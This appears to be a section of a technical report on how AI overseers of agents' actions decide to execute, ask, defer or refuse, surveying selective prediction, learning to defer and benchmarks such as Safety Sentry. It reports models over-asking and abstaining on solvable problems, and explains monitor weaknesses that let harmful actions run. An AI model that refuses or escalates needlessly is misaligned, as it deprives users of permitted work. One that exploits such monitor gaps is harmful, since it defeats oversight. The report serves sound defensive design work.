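Suppose an overseer judges ten cases, and its verdicts on the ones it ranks seventh and tenth by confidence are wrong. If it answers all ten, its risk is 20%. If it stays silent on the least confident case, coverage falls to 90% and risk to 11%. Staying silent on the next two lowers coverage to 70% but raises risk to 14%, because it had both of them right. Staying silent on a fourth removes the remaining error, so coverage is 60% and risk is zero. Staying silent therefore reduces risk only to the extent that the wrong answers have the lowest confidence. Scores used this way need to rank the cases well but don't have to be calibrated probabilities, whereas a threshold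 derived from a loss matrix requires calibration.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method for choosing the threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed upper bound. The designer picks a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, and collects m labelled cases that the model did not train on. The software then does the following:

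1. It sorts the cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. It calculates a bound b, the true error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ/log₂ m (with log₂ m rounded up).
4. If b is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, which raises coverage. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

The search takes about log₂ m rounds, and dividing δ by that number corrects for trying several thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with δ set to 0.1%. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it.

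| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on answered images |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer everything) | 100% | 6.5% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Getting the error rate below 1% meant deferring on about a fifth of the images. A designer can instead set the coverage (the share of cases the model decides itself), say at 96%, and estimate the threshold that produces it, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes.

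#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. An agent that starts a different kind of work breaks this assumption, and so does an attacker who tries variations of a command.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate, and it treats all errors alike. If 2% of actions are harmful, an overseer that approves everything would meet a 2% error target at full coverage while approving every harmful action. A designer should therefore set a separate target for false approvals.

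Low error targets also require a lot of data. With δ at 0.1%, guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1% takes about 9,500 answered cases with no errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that if the confidence scores rank cases badly, the bound remains valid but can be far from the target.

### Learning to defer

Selective prediction ignores what happens after the model stays silent. Learning to defer includes it in the loss. In this literature an "expert" is whoever decides next, whether a person or another model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss on each case as

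- the model's error, if the model decides
- the expert's error plus an optional fee c, if the model defers

If every error costs 1, the best rule is to defer when

P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > c

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the same rule for general losses: defer if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the fee. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes abstaining as the special case of deferral to a single expert with a constant cost. Shaikh's rule for escalating to a larger model has the same form, but learning to defer estimates the expert's accuracy separately for each case.

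#### Why the least confident case may not be the one to defer

Suppose the expert is the user and the fee is 0.05. The probabilities below are invented.

| | A script for an unusual database | The branch deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer is right | 60% | 80% |
| User is right | 55% | 98% |
| Gain from deferring, before the fee | −5 points | +18 points |

An overseer that defers whenever its confidence is below 70% would send the user the script and decide the deletion itself. It should do the opposite, because the user understands the script even less well than the overseer does but knows which branches they meant. The confidence rule leads to an average of 0.65 errors on the two cases, compared with 0.42 for the opposite choices. Both approaches defer one case, so the fee is the same.

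In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied cascades, in which a small model passes hard cases to a larger one. Deferring whenever the small model's confidence falls below a threshold works as well as the best possible rule if the benefit of deferring always rises as that confidence falls. This happens, for example, when the larger model is equally accurate on every case. The threshold is also highly competitive in many ordinary classification tasks.

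A confidence threshold can do badly if the second model is a specialist that is good at only some cases. It also wastes fees on cases that nobody can judge, such as those with unreliable labels, because both models can only guess. And if the kind of cases changes, the first model's confidence can become misleading. For these situations, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small additional model to predict the benefit of deferring, using examples for which they know both models' answers. This did significantly better than the confidence threshold.

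Human reviewers of agents are probably specialists in this sense. Users know what they asked for, but many can't judge an unfamiliar command. In the wildlife-photograph experiment, people did little better than guessing on the cases the model had deferred.

### Training the model and the deferral rule together

A designer can train the overseer first and add a deferral rule later, or train both together. Mozannar and Sontag argue for training them together, using a constructed example. The data contain a larger and a smaller group, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The model can only draw a straight line between the classes. If it is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

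An overseer trained this way may learn to rely on the reviewer and be poor at the cases the reviewer usually handles. If the reviewer is asleep and the software uses the overseer's best guess, the overseer could do worse than one that trained alone. A designer who trains the two together should make the software block by default when a review times out, or keep a separate model for when nobody is available.

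#### The surrogate loss

Standard training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. An error count can't guide these steps, because most of them leave the count unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same decisions as minimizing the real loss.

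Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. The model assigns probabilities to all the labels and to "defer", and these add up to 1. If y is the correct label and m is the expert's answer, the loss on one example is

loss = −log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer)

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for giving the correct label a high probability. The second rewards it for giving "defer" a high probability, but only on examples that the expert got right.

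With unlimited data, the model's outputs approach

p(label) = P(label is correct) / (1 + a)

p(defer) = a / (1 + a)

where a is the probability that the expert is right. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being legitimate and a 30% chance of being harmful, and the expert is right 90% of the time on such actions. The outputs are then 37% for "allow", 16% for "block" and 47% for "defer". The model defers, as it should, since 90% is higher than 70%.

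This version has no extra penalty for deferring and treats all errors alike. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version in which every option has its own penalty on each example. The weight on an option's log term is the largest penalty on that example minus the option's own penalty. An overseer's designer would need the general version to penalize false approvals more than false blocks.

#### Getting the expert's answers

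The training data must include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones. Standard methods with several experts need an answer from every expert on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to at most one answer per example. Its method picks an expert at random and is more likely to request the answer if the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It weights each answer by one divided by its chance of being requested, which corrects for the uneven sampling. In the paper's tests, this matched the accuracy of standard training while using less than 40% of the expert queries.

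The weighting matters when training on an overseer's own logs. Those logs contain a person's answer only for the cases the overseer escalated, so they provide little evidence of how well people would judge the rest. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the other cases, each chosen with a known probability, would fill that gap. Someone also has to establish the right answer to each case separately, because a reviewer's approval doesn't prove that an action was safe.

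### Why more places to defer to can make training worse

An overseer might be able to defer to one of several experts, such as the user, a security team, a database administrator or a stronger model. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding an expert can do a lot of harm in training, even though an extra expert, like an extra verdict, can't hurt an ideal decider.

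The usual method extends Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate by adding one "defer" output for each expert. All the labels and experts then share a total probability of 1, and the training rewards every expert that was right. The label probabilities approach

p(label) = P(label is correct) / (1 + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_J)

for J experts with accuracies a₁ to a_J. For the action with a 70% chance of being legitimate, the gap between "allow" and "block" is 40 percentage points with no experts. With one expert who is right 90% of the time it is 21 points, and with 20 such experts it is 2. The order of the labels is still correct, but with limited data the model has trouble learning such a small difference. This is a form of underfitting, meaning that the model fails to learn patterns that are present in its training data.

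Liu and colleagues measured the effect with simulated experts on dog breeds. As the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, the whole system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0%. With a variant that trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and expert, the error rate rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. With human experts, going from two to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% on one dataset and from 1.3% to 3.4% on another.

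Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per example, the one the model already scores highest among those who were right. This kept the error rate on dog breeds at 41.3% with 20 experts. With eight human experts, the error rate was 13.4% on the first dataset and 2.0% on the second.

#### Separate outputs for labels and experts

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that PiCCE creates a different problem. If two experts are right and one has a slightly higher score, training raises that score and lowers the other, so the model may never learn to use a specialist who is rarely needed. In a synthetic test of this, on cases where the specialist and another expert were both right, PiCCE never chose the specialist, while their own method chose it with a probability of 99.4%.

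That method stops labels and experts from competing. The label probabilities add up to 1 among themselves, and each expert j has a separate output u_j, which estimates the probability that this expert is right. The loss is

loss = −log p(y) − (λ/J) × Σ [t_j log u_j + (1 − t_j) log(1 − u_j)]

where t_j is 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the expert estimates count in training. The model defers to the best expert if that expert's u_j is higher than the largest label probability. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system on CIFAR-10, with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlaps.

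| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Model alone, never defers | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, extended | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |

Only the method with separate outputs did better than never deferring, and only by about one point. With real people's answers to similar images, it reached 96.2%, but most of the other methods reached 95–96% and the model alone reached 89%, so there being able to defer at all mattered far more than the choice of loss. On a third task, predicting the type of forest on a piece of land, deferring slightly lowered the system's accuracy, from the 94.1% its own classifier would have achieved alone to 93.4%.

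None of these experiments involved agents' actions. An overseer that can defer to one user and one stronger model divides its label probabilities by at most three, so the problem is probably mild. A company that routes cases to 20 teams should take it more seriously. Separate outputs are also more useful in a log, because they record how likely the overseer thought each reviewer was to be right.

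### Safety Sentry

An overseer can also learn "ask" as an ordinary label. Chen and colleagues trained Safety Sentry this way, with the verdicts execute, ask and refuse. Each training example has exactly one correct verdict, so the labels aren't diluted by adding up rewards for different experts. But the training includes no information about how well users answer. Safety Sentry therefore learns to ask when a labelling guide recommends it, which isn't necessarily when asking would lead to a better decision.

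#### Data and labels

The data consist of 9,203 steps from agents' work. Each includes the user's task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes notes on the user's preferences. About half come from agents that Chen and colleagues ran on eight working business applications, including a password manager and a medical records system. The rest come from five public benchmarks.

Two language models independently labelled every step using a guide with fourteen patterns. Four call for "execute", five for "ask" and five for "refuse". Chen and colleagues settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set themselves. Human agreement on the test labels was 92%, so a score much above that would mean little.

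The user's notes can change the correct verdict. In one pair of examples, an agent tries to create a password-free public link to a customer document. The verdict is "ask" if the notes require a password for that file, and "execute" if, according to the notes, the file is cleared for public reading without one. Notes never change a "refuse" verdict, though some are written to look like an attacker's attempt to do so.

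#### Three tokens and one threshold

Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, and added three tokens to its vocabulary, one for each verdict. They trained it on 7,767 of the examples. Because each verdict is a single token, software can read off its probability. The adjustable number from the first section is a threshold τ, which the software compares with

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

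Unless "refuse" is the most probable token, the verdict is "execute" if q is at least τ and "ask" otherwise. With probabilities of 60% for "execute", 30% for "ask" and 10% for "refuse", q is 0.67, so the verdict is "execute" if τ is 0.65 and "ask" if τ is 0.68.

One weakness of the formula is that q ignores the probability of "refuse". If the probabilities are 50% for execute, 2% for ask and 48% for refuse, q is 0.96 and the action runs at any ordinary threshold. If those probabilities were even roughly calibrated, running the action would be the wrong choice under a loss matrix that treats false approvals as much worse than false blocks. A designer could fix this by adding a second threshold that stops any action whose probability of "refuse" is above a few percent.

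#### Results

Chen and colleagues define two error rates for the boundary that τ moves:

- The over-ask rate is the share of actions labelled "execute" on which the overseer asks.
- The under-ask rate is the share of actions labelled "ask" that the overseer executes.

They also report refusal recall, the share of actions labelled "refuse" that the overseer refuses. The test set has 1,436 steps, of which the overseer should allow 38%, ask a question about 34% and refuse 28%.

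| Model | Accuracy | Refusal recall | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 69.9% | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely asks a needless question only because it rarely asks at all. A low over-ask rate is therefore good only if the under-ask rate is also low. Neither rate includes the worst mistake, executing an action labelled "refuse". Safety Sentry failed to refuse 7.3% of those actions, and refusal recall doesn't show how many of those failures led to the action running and how many led to a question.

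The comparison favours Safety Sentry because only it was trained for this task. It learned from thousands of examples labelled with the full guide, while the other models received a short prompt that summarized the criteria. The result shows that training a small model on a specific policy works very well, but the larger models may not have worse judgement about risk, since some of their "errors" may be reasonable verdicts under a different policy.

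Chen and colleagues chose the threshold τ = 0.68 using the test set. When they instead used 0.65, chosen on separate data, accuracy hardly changed. But the best threshold varied a lot between applications: 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. Finding the best threshold for an application requires labelled steps from that application.

Harmless actions also make up a far larger share of real traffic than of this test. In the first section's batch of 1,000 actions, 980 are harmless. If all of those should run without a question, an over-ask rate of 5.1% produces about 50 needless questions, more than the 40 cases the overseer in that example passed on in total.

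#### An application it had not seen

To test Safety Sentry on an unfamiliar application, Chen and colleagues kept the email server Mailu out of the training data. On Mailu, accuracy fell to 85.4% and the over-ask rate rose to 16.5%, or about 160 needless questions in the same batch. Refusal recall remained high at 93.5%, and the under-ask rate was 7.7%.

On Mailu, Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to 4.5, which suggests that much of the original lead came from familiarity with the applications. The Mailu test has only 198 steps, so the 4.5-point lead amounts to nine steps and could be due to chance. The reported percentages also seem to imply that the number of steps labeled "execute" was 97 for some models and 78 for others, so comparisons between models on Mailu are rough.

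#### User preferences

Training on examples with users' notes made Safety Sentry more accurate on cases with notes. On pairs of examples where adding a note changes the correct verdict, Safety Sentry was right on 87.0% of the versions with notes, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 52.2% for GPT-5.5. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples with notes from the training data, accuracy on test cases with notes fell from 87.5% to 74.3%, while accuracy on cases without notes fell by less than two points.

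Contradictory or outdated notes caused the most trouble. In a separate test with 100 examples, they lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% and raised the under-ask rate from 5.7% to 12%. An overseer that reads stored preferences therefore needs a way to remove old permissions, such as an expiry date.

### Learned escalation in content moderation

Online platforms have a similar problem on a larger scale, since they must decide which of a model's judgements about posts and videos a person should check. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, trained a second, very simple model to make that choice.

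A language model labels the content by answering "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second model, a ridge regression, predicts whether that label is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities of the four answers, the confidence that the language model states in words, and whether it chose one of the "inconclusive" answers. If the predicted probability that the label is correct is below a threshold, the case goes to a reviewer. This is closer to selective prediction than to learning to defer, because the system doesn't estimate how well the reviewer will do and assumes that every review corrects the error.

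Bachar and colleagues compared this learned rule with three standard confidence measures on text from OpenAI's moderation dataset. The learned rule had the lowest cost for all seven language models tested. With GPT-4o mini, it escalated 148 of about 900 cases, while the best standard measure escalated 331. They report that the cost fell from $132 to $38, and that trusting every label would have cost $127.

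#### Recounting the savings

Those dollar figures overstate the benefit of escalating. The cost formula adds the cost of an error when the system misses one and subtracts it when a reviewer catches one, so every error counts twice. The published scores imply that the learned rule caught 105 of the 150 errors. The totals below count each error once and are in units of the cost of one error. A review costs 0.64 units, based on the ratio that Bachar and colleagues give.

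| Policy | Missed errors | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Best standard confidence measure | 33 | 331 | 245 |
| Learned rule | 45 | 148 | 140 |

The learned rule is still much better than the standard measure, but it lowers the total penalty by only about 7% compared with having no reviewers. If reviewers left more than about one in ten of the errors they saw uncorrected, even that reduction would disappear. The reduction is small mainly because each review carries such a large penalty here. In this report's running example, a question is only a hundredth as bad as a false approval, so a rule that caught 105 of 150 false approvals with 148 questions would be well worth using.

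Results on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages were more mixed. On the paper's own metric, the learned rule did better than the best standard measure for six of nine language models, tied for two and did slightly worse for one. For two of the nine, it did worse than trusting every label.

#### Reasons for being unsure

The two "inconclusive" answers indicate different problems. "Inconclusive evidence" means that evidence, such as a transcript, is missing or unclear, and Bachar and colleagues suggest sending those cases to senior reviewers. "Inconclusive definition" means that the policy doesn't cover the case and needs to be changed. An overseer's designer could also use the second answer to find where the overseer's rules need changing. If the overseer keeps asking about deletions on shared servers because its rules don't mention them, adding a rule would prevent more questions than answering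 each one separately.

Asking the language model to reason step by step before answering made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left the reasoning out of their reported results. A designer who adds a reasoning step to an overseer should set the escalation threshold again, because the old one may let cases through only because the model has become more confident.

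## How the list of options changes a language model's verdicts

Designers who can't train an overseer usually describe the verdicts in a prompt to a general-purpose model. In experiments, how often a language model declines to decide seems to depend more on how the prompt offers that option than on how bad a mistake would be. This is good reason to doubt decision theory's assumption that a model will choose an added verdict only where that verdict has the lowest expected loss, and won't change its verdicts in other cases.

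### Adding "Unknown" to a true/false question

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed enough facts to determine whether a conclusion was true or false, and the model had to decide which. When they added "Unknown" to the possible answers, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 8.8 to 38.7 points, depending on the model and the set of problems.

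Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. The evidence for this is weakened by the instructions, which still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, so the models could infer what the random word meant. But the test does show that a model will supply a meaning for a verdict that nobody has defined.

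The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option and made the models choose "true" or "false" on the problems they had abandoned. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Assuming the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 32% of the answers and guessed another 34% correctly. About half of the correct answers lost to "Unknown" were therefore probably lucky guesses, and the other half were answers the models could have given. Losing the lucky guesses is an improvement for an overseer that judges dangerous commands. The 66% may be slightly high because the new prompt told the models that the problem was solvable and that they should pay more attention.

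"Unknown" still carried some information. The models chose it on 85.1% of the problems that had no answer, about 2.5 times as often as on the solvable ones. Their explanations were less useful, because when the researchers asked why they had abstained on solvable problems, the models attributed it to the problem rather than their own limits at least 94.6% of the time. An overseer's report that a request is ambiguous is therefore not proof that it is.

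On ordinary four-option exam questions, adding "Unknown" reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points, and the models chose it about 2% of the time. Labelling the true/false answers A, B and C changed little, so the layout doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps "unknown" is a normal answer to a logic problem but not to an exam question, which nearly always has one right answer. The question of whether an action is safe seems closer to a logic problem.

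Larger models were less affected. In the Gemma 4 family, models trained to follow instructions chose "Unknown" less often as their size increased. The researchers say the three commercial models, which ran on a partner company's computers, performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact percentages may not apply to those versions.

These were reasoning questions, not safety reviews, but an overseer that reacted to an "ask" verdict in the same way would send about 345 of the first section's 1,000 actions to a person instead of 40.

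### Implicit escalation thresholds

A model that can escalate usually does so when its confidence falls below some level, even if nobody has set that level. *Act or Escalate?* measured this level in eight models. Each model made predictions from records of real human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

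All eight models escalated less when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but their thresholds differed widely. The table gives each model's threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. No threshold is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't say how bad an error is compared with an escalation. Under Chow's rule, if an error is R times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 1 − 1/R. The last column gives the R that each model's threshold implies.

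| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied badness of an error, relative to an escalation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite number |

A threshold over 100% means that the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. A model's size doesn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A designer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could therefore see escalations fall sharply even with the same prompt.

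The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of online comment.

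#### Stating costs and allowing reasoning

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice this threshold required.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
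| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason before deciding. Either change helped GPT-5-mini, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. Even with the best combination, one choice in eight was wrong, though the problem needs only one comparison. The runs with more reasoning used just 50 cases per condition, so their percentages are rough.

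#### Why the fine-tuned model looks perfect

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, raised Qwen3.5-9B to nearly 100%, including on film recommendations, a task left out of the training. The examples taught it to work out the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiply it by how many times worse an error is than escalating, and escalate if the result is above 1. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 70% and an error is four times as bad as escalating, the result is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, so the model escalates.

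The score therefore measures whether the model can read a number and do arithmetic with it. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. The score stayed that high because the exact accuracy often doesn't matter. If an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, any accuracy in that range calls for escalation. When an error is four times as bad, the made-up accuracy usually leads the model to act regardless of its true accuracy, and its score fell to between 48% and 68%.

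An overseer reviewing an unfamiliar command has no such hint, and estimating the probability of harm is the hard part of the review. For common actions, a designer could supply a similar hint from past reviews, such as the share of deletions on shared servers that turned out to be harmful. For other actions, the fine-tuning result shows only that a small model can learn to apply a cost rule once it has a good estimate of the probability.

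### When the prompt states a penalty

Models that abstain too readily in one experiment hardly ever abstain in others. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models that they would gain one point for a right answer, get nothing for abstaining and lose a stated number of points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models answered almost everything, even when the penalty was 100. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same behaviour in 11 leading models.

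Wang and colleagues then had software apply the rule to the confidence each model stated. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. For example, GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Having software make the decision removes one source of error but doesn't correct the models' overconfidence.

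*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) helps explain why some experiments find too much abstention and others too little. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, though it should have made the models abstain more often.

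The same models could look reckless or overly cautious depending on one line unrelated to the stakes. Moon also gave them the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, but their choices still barely responded to the threshold. These models have at most eight billion parameters, and larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites tests in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

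Moon also tried having software apply the threshold. In a separate conversation, each model judged whether its earlier answer was right, and Moon used labelled questions to turn that judgement into a calibrated probability. The software compared this probability with the threshold, so a stricter threshold could never lead to more answers. However, when Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and tested the method on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than adding the "I abstain" line.

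### Three options compared with two

The closest thing to a controlled test of a longer list is a study of medical diagnosis, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026). It used 200 test cases, made by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients. The model Qwen 3.8 27B judged every case twice, with a different list of options each time. With the shorter list, it could diagnose or abstain. With the longer list, it could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, and after asking it had to diagnose or defer. The counts below follow from the published results.

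| Final result | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the longer list, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses, a statistically significant drop, and only two fewer wrong ones. An ideal decider would have done at least as well as before. Qwen gave up or changed 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses (41%), nearly the same share as the wrong diagnoses it corrected or referred to a clinician (14 of 32, or 44%).

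Qwen also asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The prompt didn't say whether more evidence existed, which makes the mistake understandable. An overseer would be in the same position if its prompt didn't list the checks it could request. Qwen went on to diagnose correctly 43.8% of the time after an answer to a question it had chosen and 38.1% of the time after a randomly chosen fact, a difference that could be due to chance.

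There is less evidence from safety systems. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) let an overseer of agents' planned actions defer as well as accept or reject. They found that the option to defer did not restore the overseer's ability to tell bad plans from good ones when it reviewed many steps at once. They had to change the prompt to add this option, so they don't directly compare error rates with and without it.

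*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a filter that blocked prompts above one risk score with a version that also reviewed some of the chatbot's answers. The second version refused fewer safe prompts (4.0% instead of 10.8%) but answered more harmful ones (5.6% instead of 2.4%). With this report's example losses of 100 for a harmful approval and 4 for a false block, and counting no loss for the reviews themselves, the second version has the lower average loss if fewer than about 8% of prompts are harmful. The two versions also used different thresholds, so these differences can't be attributed to the reviews alone.

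### Order, wording and scales

Many studies use a language model as a judge of other models' answers, which is similar to an overseer's job. The order of the options seems to matter little. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), swapping the order changed 2 of 2,269 labels from one family of judges and 9 of 2,304 from another. Ling and colleagues likewise found that moving "Unknown" within the list changed abstention by at most 4.1 points.

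Longer instructions have a larger effect, which can be missed if only accuracy is measured. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt. But wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with detailed instructions and examples. At about 21 errors per 600 answers, that is a drop from roughly 17 wrongly accepted answers to 11. For an overseer, these would be false approvals, so the longer prompt could be safer even if its accuracy were no higher.

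The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Reducing reasoning had no significant effect on accuracy or on the type of error. This differs from the result of the escalation experiment, perhaps because these judges were given the correct answer and didn't have to weigh any downsides.

A judge can also return a score, which software then turns into a verdict. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that scores from 1 to 5 matched the labels of parents and specialists better than direct "acceptable" or "unacceptable" verdicts. The researchers chose the threshold for converting scores into verdicts on the same data they used for the comparison, which favours the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because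 they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range.

The randomness setting can also change how often a judge abstains. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), setting a Qwen judge's randomness to zero reduced wrong verdicts by an estimated 12.8 points and raised abstentions by 14.7 points. By that estimate, the change is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 87% as bad as a wrong verdict.

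None of these experiments varies only the number of verdicts available to an overseer of agents' actions while keeping the cases and instructions the same. The size of the effect in a real overseer is therefore unknown, and a designer has to measure it.

### Writing and testing the prompt

The most useful precaution is to get a probability of harm separately from the verdict and let software apply the loss matrix. *CATWAY* supports this, since its external rule had a lower average loss than a prompt containing the same losses. Safety Sentry gets a similar separation from the probabilities of its verdict tokens. If a second model call would take too long, the overseer can return the probability and the verdict in one answer. The designer can then count how often the two conflict, although a model that writes the verdict first may choose a probability to match it.

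The prompt should define each verdict by what happens next. "Abstain if unsure" leaves the model to guess the consequence, so the prompt could instead read "abstain: you give no judgement, and the action runs". The definition of "ask" could specify that the agent will wait for the user, and that of "request information" could list the checks that the software can run. Nobody seems to have tested whether such definitions improve an overseer's choices. Moon's results suggest that they won't make a small model weigh costs properly, but the model would at least not have to invent a meaning for a verdict, as the models did for "Cerulean".

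To test an added verdict, a designer can run the overseer on the same labelled actions with and without it and record how the verdict on each action changes. The new verdict is useful if it mainly replaces wrong ones. If it replaces right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate, as it did with Qwen's diagnoses, the overseer is mostly handing over cases it could have judged correctly. The designer should also randomize the order of the options in these tests. If the verdict on an action changes with the order, the overseer hasn't judged it reliably, and a person should examine it.

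The designer should repeat all of this whenever the model changes, including when a supplier updates it under the same name. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to a model's abstentions to find the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The designer can use that method, or a simpler check that compares the share of cases receiving each verdict before and after the change. With 400 test actions, each share has a margin of error of at most about five percentage points, which is small enough to catch a change as large as the one between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. To catch a change in how the overseer treats rare harmful actions, the designer needs a separate test set of such actions.

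## Measuring an overseer with more than two verdicts

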